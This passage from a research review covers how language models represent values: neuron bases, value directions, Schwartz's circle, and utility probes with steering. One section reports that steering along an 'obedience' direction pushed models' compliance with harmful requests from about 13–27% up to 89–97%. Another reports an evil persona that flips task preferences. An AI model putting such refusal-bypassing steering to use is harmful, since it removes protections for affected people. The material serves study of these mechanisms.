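The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. It kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a much larger number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A description in terms of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even though it uses a smaller share of them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the laboratories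 knows whether the techniques work on their unpublished architectures.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, independently supports the basic picture. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model consistently contributes "John" to the output, even though it fires on seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking program and about who wrote one of the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which is encouraging for comparing directions between layers.

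A layer's neurons don't fully determine distances and angles between activations. They do provide meaningful axes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so blending neurons into new axes would change what it computes. But the scale of those axes is arbitrary. In the gated design that most current models use, doubling a neuron's ungated input weights and halving its output vector leaves the network's computation unchanged but changes the cosines between patterns of neuron activity. Models also usually have more neurons in a layer than entries in the residual stream, so there is more than one way to break down a residual-stream activation into neuron contributions.

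Neurons do offer a set of named parts that can be found without labels, and their usefulness can be tested without settling any question about angles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. For now, then, getting the most accurate reading of a concept still requires fitting a direction to labelled data.

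## Finding directions for value concepts

The simplest way to find a direction for a value is the difference of averages from the fair-treatment example. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, apply it to responses that the model wrote itself. They average one layer's activations over all tokens of a response $r$ to get $\bar a(r)$, and then compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|R_+|}\sum_{r\in R_+}\bar a(r)\;-\;\frac{1}{|R_-|}\sum_{r\in R_-}\bar a(r),$$

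where $R_+$ contains the responses that express the value and $R_-$ those that don't. The main alternative is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction. In a comparison on political concepts, *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes detected the concepts most consistently, and that the difference of averages also worked.

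### What goes into the contrast

Anything else that differs between the two sets of texts also ends up in the direction. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, found this problem when they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for texts with and without the value of security. The texts with it often used words like "digital" and "financial", while the texts without it rarely touched on those topics. The two sets shared only 3 of their 25 most frequent content words.

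Suppose the first entry of a toy activation tracks security and the second tracks finance. If the security texts average (2, 3) and the other texts average (0, 0), the direction is the difference, (2, 3), divided by its length, about 3.6. A note about bank fees with activation (0, 4) then gets a reading of 3.3, while a story about a parent checking the locks, with activation (2, 0), gets 1.1. If both sets of texts are equally about finance, the averages are (2, 3) and (0, 3), the direction is (1, 0), and the readings become 0 for the note and 2 for the story.

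Jin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each security text so that the characters act on the opposite value but the scene, pronouns and sentence structure stay the same. This raised the number of shared frequent words from 3 to 17. Three people checked a sample of the texts for all ten values and found 95% to 99% of them suitable. The full method, which also includes a steering step, is called ConVA. It steered models better with matched pairs than with unmatched texts, and a hundred pairs per value were enough.

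Even with matched texts, researchers must choose what to contrast a value with. In the security pairs, "freely" and "unpredictability" were among the frequent words of the negative texts but not of the positive ones, so the direction probably runs from freedom to safety rather than from indifference to safety. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) instead always uses matched sentences without moral content as negative examples. It trains one probe for each of six moral concerns at each of 16 layers, which gives 96 directions per model. Such a probe could do well just by detecting that a sentence is about morality, because its training doesn't require it to distinguish one concern from another, such as care from loyalty.

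The researcher also has to pick a layer. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose the layer where the probe's output correlated best with the labels. The correlation rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell or fluctuated, but the chosen layer ranged from the 8th of 42 in one model to the 25th of 36 in another. Han and colleagues chose the layer where steering changed questionnaire scores the most. ConVA steers at every layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering tends to make the text less fluent. These criteria can pick out different layers, because a layer can carry information that later layers never use.

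An average of the activations over all the tokens in a text mostly reflects what the text is about. The activations at the last token probably reflect more of what the model is about to write. Either choice is acceptable, but two projects that choose differently may measure rather different things and both report "the direction for security".

### Two theories of human values

Researchers can test a single direction by seeing how well it sorts new texts. With a set of directions, they can also check whether the angles between them match what psychologists know about how values relate in people.

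The usual standard is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who prize achievement tend to prize power too, while values on opposite sides conflict, as achievement does with benevolence. The original version has ten values and a later one has 19. The values form four larger groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The theory rests on questionnaires from many countries.

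Moral Foundations Theory instead sorts moral concerns into a few foundations, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality, then groups care and equality as "individualizing" and the other four as "binding". The theory doesn't arrange the foundations in a circle or treat any of them as opposites, so it predicts much less about the angles between their directions.

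### Steering Geometry

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) compared the directions of 20 values with Schwartz's circle. The twentieth value, objectivity, was added in earlier work on classifying arguments. The dataset has 26,428 samples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer meant to be neutral about it. Nearly all (25,517) come from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values, and the rest come from psychological questionnaires. In the samples from arguments, the answer that expresses the value is the original human-written premise, and a language model wrote the neutral one. The main experiments used 200 samples per value.

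From these samples they computed a direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 directions, scaled the results to length one and took the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. The theory supplies a prediction for every pair. If 20 values sit evenly around a circle, neighbours are 18° apart, and two values $k$ steps apart should have a cosine of

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k).$$

That is 0.95 for neighbours such as caring for one's group and concern for all people, 0 for values five steps apart, and −1 for opposites. The main score is the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines, which compares the order in which they put the 190 pairs. (The cosines are the ordinary kind, so the earlier doubts about the choice of inner product apply here too.)

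The neutral answers mostly raise objections, such as cost or side effects, so each direction partly captures the difference between supporting and opposing a proposal. Each direction also captures a difference between human and machine prose. Subtracting the average removes these differences to the extent that they are the same for all 20 values.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested seven methods for finding a direction. Four start from the difference between the activations for positive and neutral answers. CAA takes the difference between the two averages. SAS computes the difference using the features of a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves them along a curved path. The other three methods search for any vector that makes the model favour the positive answer. In the table, "gain" is the percentage-point increase in how often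 the model picks the value-aligned answer out of two when it is steered.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B base | Qwen3.5-9B instruction-tuned | Gain, Qwen base | Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | .22 | .13 | – | .24 | – |
| SAS | .51 | .33 | 10.0 | .42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | .46 | .24 | 11.7 | .50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | .40 | .20 | 9.4 | .49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | .27 | .21 | 9.7 | .31 | 6.6 |
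| BiPO (optimised) | .12 | −.01 | 8.9 | .11 | 6.3 |
| OPT (optimised) | .11 | .06 | 9.6 | −.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer (optimised) | .03 | −.06 | 5.5 | −.04 | 7.5 |

The remaining columns show rank correlations with the circle. On the Qwen base model, the best method reaches 0.51, more than twice the correlation for raw activations, which are the average activations for the value-aligned answers. None of the optimised methods has a correlation reliably different from zero.

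On that model, the optimised vectors steer almost as well as the others (COLD-Steer is clearly weaker), so a vector can change a model's answers without reflecting how the model organizes values. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that a difference of averages depends on where the model places the two kinds of answers, while an optimiser can produce any vector that flips the choice. The pattern is much less clear on Llama, where three of the four difference-based methods gain 17.6 to 19.9 points and the optimised ones gain only 6.0 to 7.5.

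The geometry is also somewhat related to behaviour. When the researchers steered towards one value and tested the other 19, difference-based directions tended to raise compatible values and lower opposed ones. On Llama, the optimised vectors tended to do the reverse. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, agreement with the circle correlated at 0.84 with the first pattern of transfer. But the plain steering gain correlated with that pattern at 0.78, and such a small difference between correlations means little with 14 data points.

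Larger models match the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rises from 0.25 for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 0.46 for Qwen3.5-9B. But general ability doesn't fully explain the match, since Gemma-4-31B reaches only 0.38, below Qwen3.5-4B at 0.41.

The same pattern was weaker for the foundations in Moral Foundations Theory. With difference-based methods, the cosine between two foundations' directions was on average 0.04 to 0.10 higher when the foundations were in the same family than when they were in different families. The gap was about 0.001 for raw activations and ranged from −0.03 to 0.03 for the optimised methods.

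### What a correlation of 0.51 leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.51 means that the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking of the 190 pairs (0.51² ≈ 0.26). If someone picked two pairs of values at random and used the circle to guess which pair has the more similar directions, they would be right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. At the instruction-tuned model's correlation of 0.33, they would be right about 61% of the time.

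A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences. With SAS, cosines between values in the same family were about 0.40 higher on average than cosines between values from opposing groups. On the ideal circle this gap would be well above 1, so the difference is in the direction the theory predicts but much smaller. Some of the shortfall may come from the theory itself, because human questionnaire data also fit the circle only approximately.

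Part of the agreement may come from the dataset. Many arguments carry several value labels, so similar texts can contribute to the directions for both benevolence and universalism, which would make those directions similar in almost any model. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-label arguments as they could find, though these still made up only about half the set. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS, from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA, and from 0.22 to 0.12 for raw activations. The difference-based methods still had clearly higher correlations than the optimised ones. Their correlations also remained higher when the researchers drew new samples or had a model paraphrase every question and answer, which is evidence against writing style as the explanation.

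The reported significance, with a $p$-value below $10^{-13}$, is overstated because the calculation assumes that the 190 cosines are independent. They come from only 20 directions, each of which appears in 19 pairs. A fairer test would be to shuffle the 20 value names many times and recompute the correlation each time. The individual figures also vary more than their four decimal places suggest. For CAA on Llama-3.1-8B, the figure is 0.50 in the comparison of methods and 0.37 in the comparison of model families.

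Other groups have also found partial circles. Han and colleagues plotted directions for ten values in a small Qwen model and recovered the four larger groups fairly well. Jin and colleagues found that values in the same group had similar directions in a Llama 2 model, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. They conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with ours. A simpler explanation is that all the directions share a large common part, which Abootorabi and colleagues subtract before comparing directions.

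The drop after instruction tuning is perhaps the most informative result for measuring the values a model holds. The case for a model having values of its own is weakest for a base model, which predicts text and will continue a saint's diary as readily as a swindler's letter. Yet the base model's directions match the circle best. This is easier to explain if the geometry reflects what the model has learned about how people's values go together than if it reflects the assistant's values, because developers create most of the assistant's character in the training that weakens the match.

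### From descriptions to decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether directions learned from abstract statements about a value carry over to concrete situations. A direction that detected only definitions of the value would be of little use. They used six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including patriotism, equality, curiosity and rest. For each value they collected 800 short passages, half interpreting a statement about the value and half on unrelated matters. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind, and the researchers trained probes to predict these ratings.

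The researchers then applied each probe to held-out passages, stories about events, and written reasoning about a choice between two actions. In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes gave higher readings on texts about their own value than on texts about other values. Keywords alone probably don't explain this, because a story can involve curiosity without using the word. One story, for example, might describe children who spend hours deciphering an old diary. For the stories, the readings also agreed well with relevance ratings from three newer language models.

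Steering had a less uniform effect. Pushing the activations along a value's direction made models more likely to judge a story relevant to the value and to choose the action that fits it, while pushing the other way made both less likely. But when the models judged abstract passages, the average stayed near 50% regardless of steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values work as stable anchors that steering can't easily move.

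The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, which seems more likely. The models were already nearly certain about the abstract passages, judging about half of them clearly relevant and half clearly irrelevant. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant". A probability of 50% then rises to 73%, but one of 99% rises only to 99.6%. For the stories and decisions, the researchers had removed the cases where the model was nearly certain, so its answers had room to shift. The asymmetry may therefore be due more to the choice of test items than to a difference between abstract and concrete values.

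### Values the model is told to express

Researchers can also instruct a model to express a value and record how its activations change, instead of collecting texts about the value. Han and colleagues tested whether this gives the same direction as when the model has no such instruction. They gave models 26,334 queries from real conversations, once with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and once with a system prompt that assigned a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. Within each condition, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two groups of responses. This gave an "intrinsic" direction without the system prompt and a "prompted" direction with it, for each of Schwartz's ten original values.

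The two directions for a value overlapped at every layer, and both could steer the model. On an English values questionnaire with a six-point scale, the intrinsic directions raised a Qwen model's scores by 1.86 on average and the prompted ones by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. After this, the intrinsic directions raised scores by only 0.23, while the prompted ones still raised them by 1.31.

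The prompted directions seem to capture obedience in addition to what the intrinsic directions capture. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48 between the differences. Han and colleagues steered along the average of these differences while a system prompt instructed the model to comply with harmful requests. On one set of such requests, compliance rose from 13% to 97% in a Llama model and from 27% to 89% in a Qwen model. This makes sense because, when a system prompt assigns a value, the responses that express the value are mostly those that followed the prompt, so the contrast also separates obedient responses from less obedient ones.

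The word "intrinsic" can also mislead. Han and colleagues use it for values that the model learned in training, but they find the direction by comparing responses from the same model that express a value with responses that don't. This gives an axis but not the model's usual position on it. A model that expressed tradition in one response out of a hundred could yield as clean a direction for tradition as a model that expressed it in half.

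### Simulating a view without holding it

A model can represent a political position without holding it. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models to write a statement by each of the 552 politicians associated with one US Congress, and recorded the activations just before the model began writing. They fitted linear probes to predict each politician's position on a standard scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), which political scientists compute from voting records. The probes used activations from *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens.

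For politicians the probes had not seen, the probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true positions, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled positions. Without further training, the same probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets when the models wrote in the outlets' names, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This suggests that the models had not merely memorized the politicians' scores, which are public.

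This measurement is excellent by the usual standards, but it tracks the speaker that the model is simulating. The reading is liberal or conservative depending on the speaker, while the network is the same in all 552 cases and cannot hold all these views. A probe for honesty or fairness could also track the simulated speaker without anyone noticing, since few people would test it on 552 speakers with known scores.

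Measuring a model's own position requires observing it when the prompt names no speaker. Kim and colleagues partly did this by reading the probes token by token while models wrote essays on policy issues, and they mention a possible conservative skew in Mistral-7B. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses votes instead of activations. It asked 42 models how they would vote on 1,221 bills and placed them on a similar scale alongside real legislators. The models covered nearly the whole range between the parties. But the prompt told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, so the results may partly describe the role it was given.

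There is also evidence that a model can recognize a value and still not act on it. *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* summarizes an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, who showed nine models examples of choices in which a moral value always came with the same surface feature, such as a kind option always written in formal language. When later choices put the value and the surface feature in different options, the models chose the option with the value only 30% of the time and otherwise chose the one with the surface feature. When told which option embodied which value, they chose correctly. The experiment tested what models infer from examples in a prompt rather than the values they already have, but it shows the same gap between recognizing a value and using it.

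### Predicting changes in values from training data

If value directions reflect more than the content of texts, they should reveal something that the texts alone don't. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tests this on Olmo-3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers measured the model's values after each training stage with 43,960 queries, each pitting two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value each response favoured, and the researchers used these judgements to rank the values, much as chess players are ranked by their results against each other.

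Values related to safety rose in the ranking during supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample responses, and fell again during direct preference optimisation, where it learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The ranking changed most during these two stages.

The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the training data alone. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected response's activation from the preferred response's and projected the difference onto all 265 value directions. They used the average projection for each value to predict how the changes would rank. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes for the preference stage.

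For comparison, the researchers ran the same calculation with vectors from a commercial text-embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This model has no access to Olmo's activations, so its vectors can only reflect the content of the texts. They still predicted the changes surprisingly well, and did better than the activations for supervised fine-tuning. Much of what the activations seemed to reveal about Olmo's future values was therefore already present in the text of the data.

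But the activations worked better than the text embeddings for preference optimisation and for narrow datasets. The clearest case is a set of programming examples with faulty code. Training on it lowered some safety-related values. The activations predicted these changes moderately well, but the text embeddings did not, since the examples look like ordinary programming.

However, the information they add may not be specific to individual values. In the test, the response that most favours a value is often a refusal, as when a model shows respect for intellectual property by declining to help. A model that becomes less willing to refuse will therefore score lower on many such values at once. Sun and colleagues found that this effect explained most of the change during preference optimisation, and they think their method probably detects refusal and little else. In a version of the test without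 refusals, the changes still correlated with how closely each value was tied to refusal, though less strongly. So 265 readings can look like a detailed profile of a model's values when they mostly reflect its willingness to refuse.

The method also failed on one harmlessness dataset. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the projection predicted that training would make Olmo safer, but it became less safe. Even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written without the training. The calculation missed this because it compared the two responses only with each other, not with Olmo's own responses.

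### Does steering settle the matter?

Defenders of value directions can point to strong evidence that steering along them changes what models do, so the directions are clearly not by-products that the network ignores. Human judges found that a Llama 2 model steered with ConVA put the target value first in 79% to 87% of its answers, compared with 30% to 43% when a prompt told it to play someone with that value. ConVA worked about as well when the prompt told the model to violate the value. Kim and colleagues used their politician probes to make essays on nine policy issues more liberal or more conservative.

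Steering a model along a political direction shows that the network uses the concept when it forms a response, but not that the model has a preference. The same direction can push the model left or right, depending on whether it is added to the activations or subtracted from them. If the model writes a more conservative essay after being steered to the right, that doesn't show where it stood before. A prompt can also make a model argue for tradition, and few people would infer from this that the model values tradition.

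Steering can also take a model far from its normal operation. ConVA uses a separate classifier to turn steering off for questions that don't involve values. Without this classifier, the Llama model's average score on four unrelated subjects of a standard knowledge test fell from 0.48 to 0.27. Steering that worsens a model's astronomy answers is changing more than its regard for security, so the model's behavior under steering may be a poor guide to how it normally uses the direction.

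A more direct test would measure the activations without changing them. Researchers would take a model's reading for security before it decides between a safe and a risky plan, then check whether the reading predicts its choice better than the wording of the plans does. If so, the reading is evidence about the model's preferences. Texts about security are not enough for this test, which needs labels from the model's own choices.

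## Predicting a model's choices from its activations

A single choice between a safe plan and a risky one is a poor label for a probe, because the model may choose differently next time and the choice doesn't show how strongly the model favours either plan. Researchers therefore collect many choices and convert them into *utilities*, one number per option, so that the difference between two utilities predicts how often the model picks one option over the other. They can then fit a linear probe that predicts an option's utility from the model's activations.

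### From choices to utilities

The usual conversion goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who assumed that an option's appeal fluctuates. Each time option $x$ comes up, its appeal is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the option with the higher draw wins. If the draws for $x$ and $y$ are independent, the gap between them is normal too. Its mean is $\mu_x-\mu_y$, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Option $x$ wins whenever the gap is positive, which happens with probability

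$$P(x\text{ beats }y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$.

Suppose fixing a bug has a mean of 1.2 and writing a slogan has a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 1.0 and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the model chooses to fix the bug with probability $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. If each variance were 2, the same difference in means would give $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%.

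Researchers count how often the model chose each option, then search for the means and variances that make all the counts most probable. The fit is good only if the choices are fairly consistent. For example, if the model usually chooses the bug over the slogan, the slogan over a poem and the poem over the bug, no set of means can reproduce all three results.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every mean leaves every difference, and so every probability, unchanged. Doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the example becomes $2/\sqrt{2+2} = 1$ again. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean the model dislikes an option, and a utility of 1.2 in one model can't be compared with 1.2 in another. Neither change affects correlations, which is one reason researchers usually report them.

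### Preferences between described outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted such utilities to 23 chat models, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes. These ranged from the trivial ("You receive a kayak") to the momentous, such as an asteroid strike or a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers showed each model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, covering both orders of the outcomes.

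The order of the two outcomes mattered most when a model had no clear preference between them. In those cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. This averaging made the utilities fit the choices much better, so Mazeika and colleagues treat the habit as a way of expressing indifference.

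Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about every pair would take too many queries. The researchers began with a random selection, fitted the utilities, and then asked mostly about pairs whose outcomes had similar mean utilities and few comparisons so far. These comparisons are more informative than one between the kayak and the asteroid, where almost any model will choose the kayak.

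Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one with the bug, the slogan and the poem. The researchers then showed the models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility from the activations. The probes' accuracy on held-out choices rose with model size and approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems exist inside the models as well as in their answers.

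The probes alone don't establish that much. The outcomes differ in obvious ways, and a probe that only detects good news would predict many of the choices, even if the network never used that information to choose. Also, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, their main method elicits *stated* preferences, since the model says which outcome it prefers but never receives it.

### Preferences between tasks

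Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They show a model two tasks and have it carry out whichever one it picks, so they observe a choice and not just an opinion. (Whether such choices are a sound standard for values is a separate question.) Their 6,000 tasks come from five public collections covering real user requests, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring values into conflict. They use 5,000 tasks for training and 1,000 for testing, with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

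The probe never sees a pair of tasks. Its input is the activation from a prompt that contains a single task, taken where the user's turn ends and before the model writes anything. If task $i$ has utility $\mu_i$ and activation $h_i$, the researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (\mu_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training tasks. Varying the penalty's strength $\alpha$ over a twentyfold range made little difference, and the correlation on validation tasks stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

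| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, held-out tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Correlation with utilities, unseen topics | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Separation of true from false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Harmful-minus-benign reading under an evil persona | reverses at one position | shrinks, no reversal |
| Change in choice from steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

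A correlation of 0.867 means that the probe accounts for about 75% of the variance in the utilities, and 0.943 means about 89%. For the second row, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 of them and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. A probe that had learned only that the model prefers mathematics tasks would do badly on this test.

An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that utilities from repeated runs on Gemma correlated at 0.94, so noise in the utilities would limit even a perfect probe to a correlation of about 0.97. It also found that a probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted which of two tasks the model would pick with only 77% accuracy. The method worked on a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, with a correlation of 0.915.

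Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a separate text encoder to test how much can be predicted from a task's text alone. The Olmo researchers also used this control. Both models' own activations gave better predictions than the encoder's output, and the advantage was larger on unseen topics. This suggests that the activations of the models tested carry information about preferences that the encoder's output lacks.

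The earlier report used a much weaker encoder, which reached only 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. It also tested the base version of Gemma, whose activations predicted the assistant's utilities at 0.63 on unseen topics, although a base model has no settled character. The base model may represent what various characters would want, or features of tasks that assistants later come to like or avoid. The gap between 0.63 and 0.82 was largest for mathematics, coding and safety-related topics such as harmful requests, all of which developers emphasise in later training.

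### Readings that move with the preference

A stricter test keeps the task fixed and changes what the model prefers. If a probe detects only what a task is about, its reading should stay roughly the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how the probe's readings and the model's choices changed. For tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 when the instruction was about cheese and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese, so that the model's preferences about cheese and mathematics could conflict.

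They also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed only one sentence in each, from a fascination with some subject to a dislike of it. They ranked 50 tasks by how much this change raised each task's reading. The task that matched the subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

One test used an evil persona, a character who takes pleasure in suffering. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. They put an answer to each request in the assistant's turn and took the probe reading at the end of the answer. For Gemma's default assistant, the harmful version scored an average of 4.52 points lower than the harmless one. Under the evil persona, it scored 1.15 points higher. The text encoder also received the persona instructions, and the gap on its probe narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't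 reverse. A control persona that claims to have subjective experience but isn't evil narrowed Gemma's gap without reversing it.

Gilg and colleagues argue from this that the direction is *evaluative*, meaning that it represents how good an option is from the model's current standpoint rather than what the option is like. The case is weaker than the headline result suggests, because the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's turn. At the end of the user's turn in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse.

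Under an instruction to lie, the text encoder's readings for true and false statements reversed, just as Gemma's did. Gilg and colleagues take this as proof that the encoder is a serious competitor, so its failure to reverse on harm is informative. That is fair, but a text encoder makes no choices, so the result also shows that a reading can reverse with the persona without any preference behind it.

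### Steering the choice

Steering gave the strongest result. Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in a prompt. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations over one task's tokens and subtracted it over the other's, with a strength of up to 6% of the average length of an activation. The probability that Gemma chose the task with the added direction rose from about 0.01 at the most negative strength to about 0.99 at the most positive. This also held when only one of the tasks was harmful.

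Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect of steering both. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the direction from one reliably made the model less likely to choose it, while adding the direction did little to make the model choose it more often. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can.

The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, even though it used pairs on which the model's choices already varied. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. That report took its direction from layer 31, close to where probes predict utilities best. In the later experiments, steering worked between layers 17 and 26 and hardly at all above layer 35, so the best layer for predicting a preference is evidently not the best one for changing it.

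Another experiment suggests why. The researchers presented the same two tasks in both orders and copied the activation at the end of the user's turn from one run into the other. Copying at layers 28 to 34 often reversed the model's choice, but copying before layer 25 or from layer 35 on almost never did. The network seems to evaluate each task at that task's own tokens, store the result at the end of the turn, and then use it to begin the answer.

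The stored result includes a position as well as a preference. In one set of runs, copying the activation into a second prompt reversed the choice 84% of the time. Copying still reversed the choice 31% of the time when the second prompt contained two entirely different tasks, presumably because the activation carried something like "pick the second one". A probe trained on prompts with two tasks could partly learn such positions, which training on single tasks avoids.

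Steering with random directions of the same length had no effect, so the preference direction does not work merely by disturbing the network. But random directions probably represent nothing in the network, which makes them a weak control. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which studies *valence*, or how pleasant or unpleasant something seems, also uses meaningful directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor/outdoor and fast/slow. It tested these directions by steering models while they answered a one-word question about their surroundings or pace, and the answers mostly moved the intended way. A direction that passes this test but does not change the model's choices would be a better control for the preference direction.

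The exact range of 0.01 to 0.99 also deserves some caution, because the researchers chose the maximum strength of 6% after seeing the results on the 150 test pairs. They describe the range as exploratory. Still, that choice is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

### A probe that reads but does not steer

At the Qwen layer the researchers tested most closely, the probe's correlation with utilities was 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. But steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06 on Qwen, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Steering at five other layers had no larger effect. When the researchers raised the steering strength fortyfold at the best layer, the change in probability stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no trend.

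This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, so the individual figures are imprecise, but an effect like Gemma's would have been obvious. Qwen-3.5-122B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that simple steering works poorly on such models. Other steering methods may succeed. The Qwen reading predicts choices very accurately, but steering has not yet provided evidence comparable to Gemma's that the network uses it.

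Even Gemma doesn't depend on the direction to make its choices, although adding the direction can control them. When the researchers removed it from the activations of every token at one or more layers, including layer 23, the model made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs.

Gilg and colleagues think the computation is spread over many directions, though they note that removing one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change. Oddly, removing a *random* direction altered more choices, with agreement between 75% and 97%. If one dimension were too little to matter, the random removals should have had little effect too.

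### Transfer between personas

A probe calibrated on the default assistant would be more useful if it also worked when the model plays another character. Gilg and colleagues tested this on Gemma with six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. They fitted separate utilities for each persona and measured how well the assistant probe's readings correlated with them. Their baseline was the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's. The probe beat the baseline for every persona. For the evil persona, the baseline correlation was −0.146 and the probe's was +0.243.

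So the readings adapt only a little, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variance. They also remain biased towards the persona on which the researchers trained the probe, which is more worrying. Over 30 pairings of the six personas, predictions from the target persona's activations correlated at 0.43 with the target's utilities, but at 0.67 with the training persona's. If someone applied such a probe to a model in an unfamiliar role, its predictions would therefore match the training persona's utilities more closely than those of the new role.

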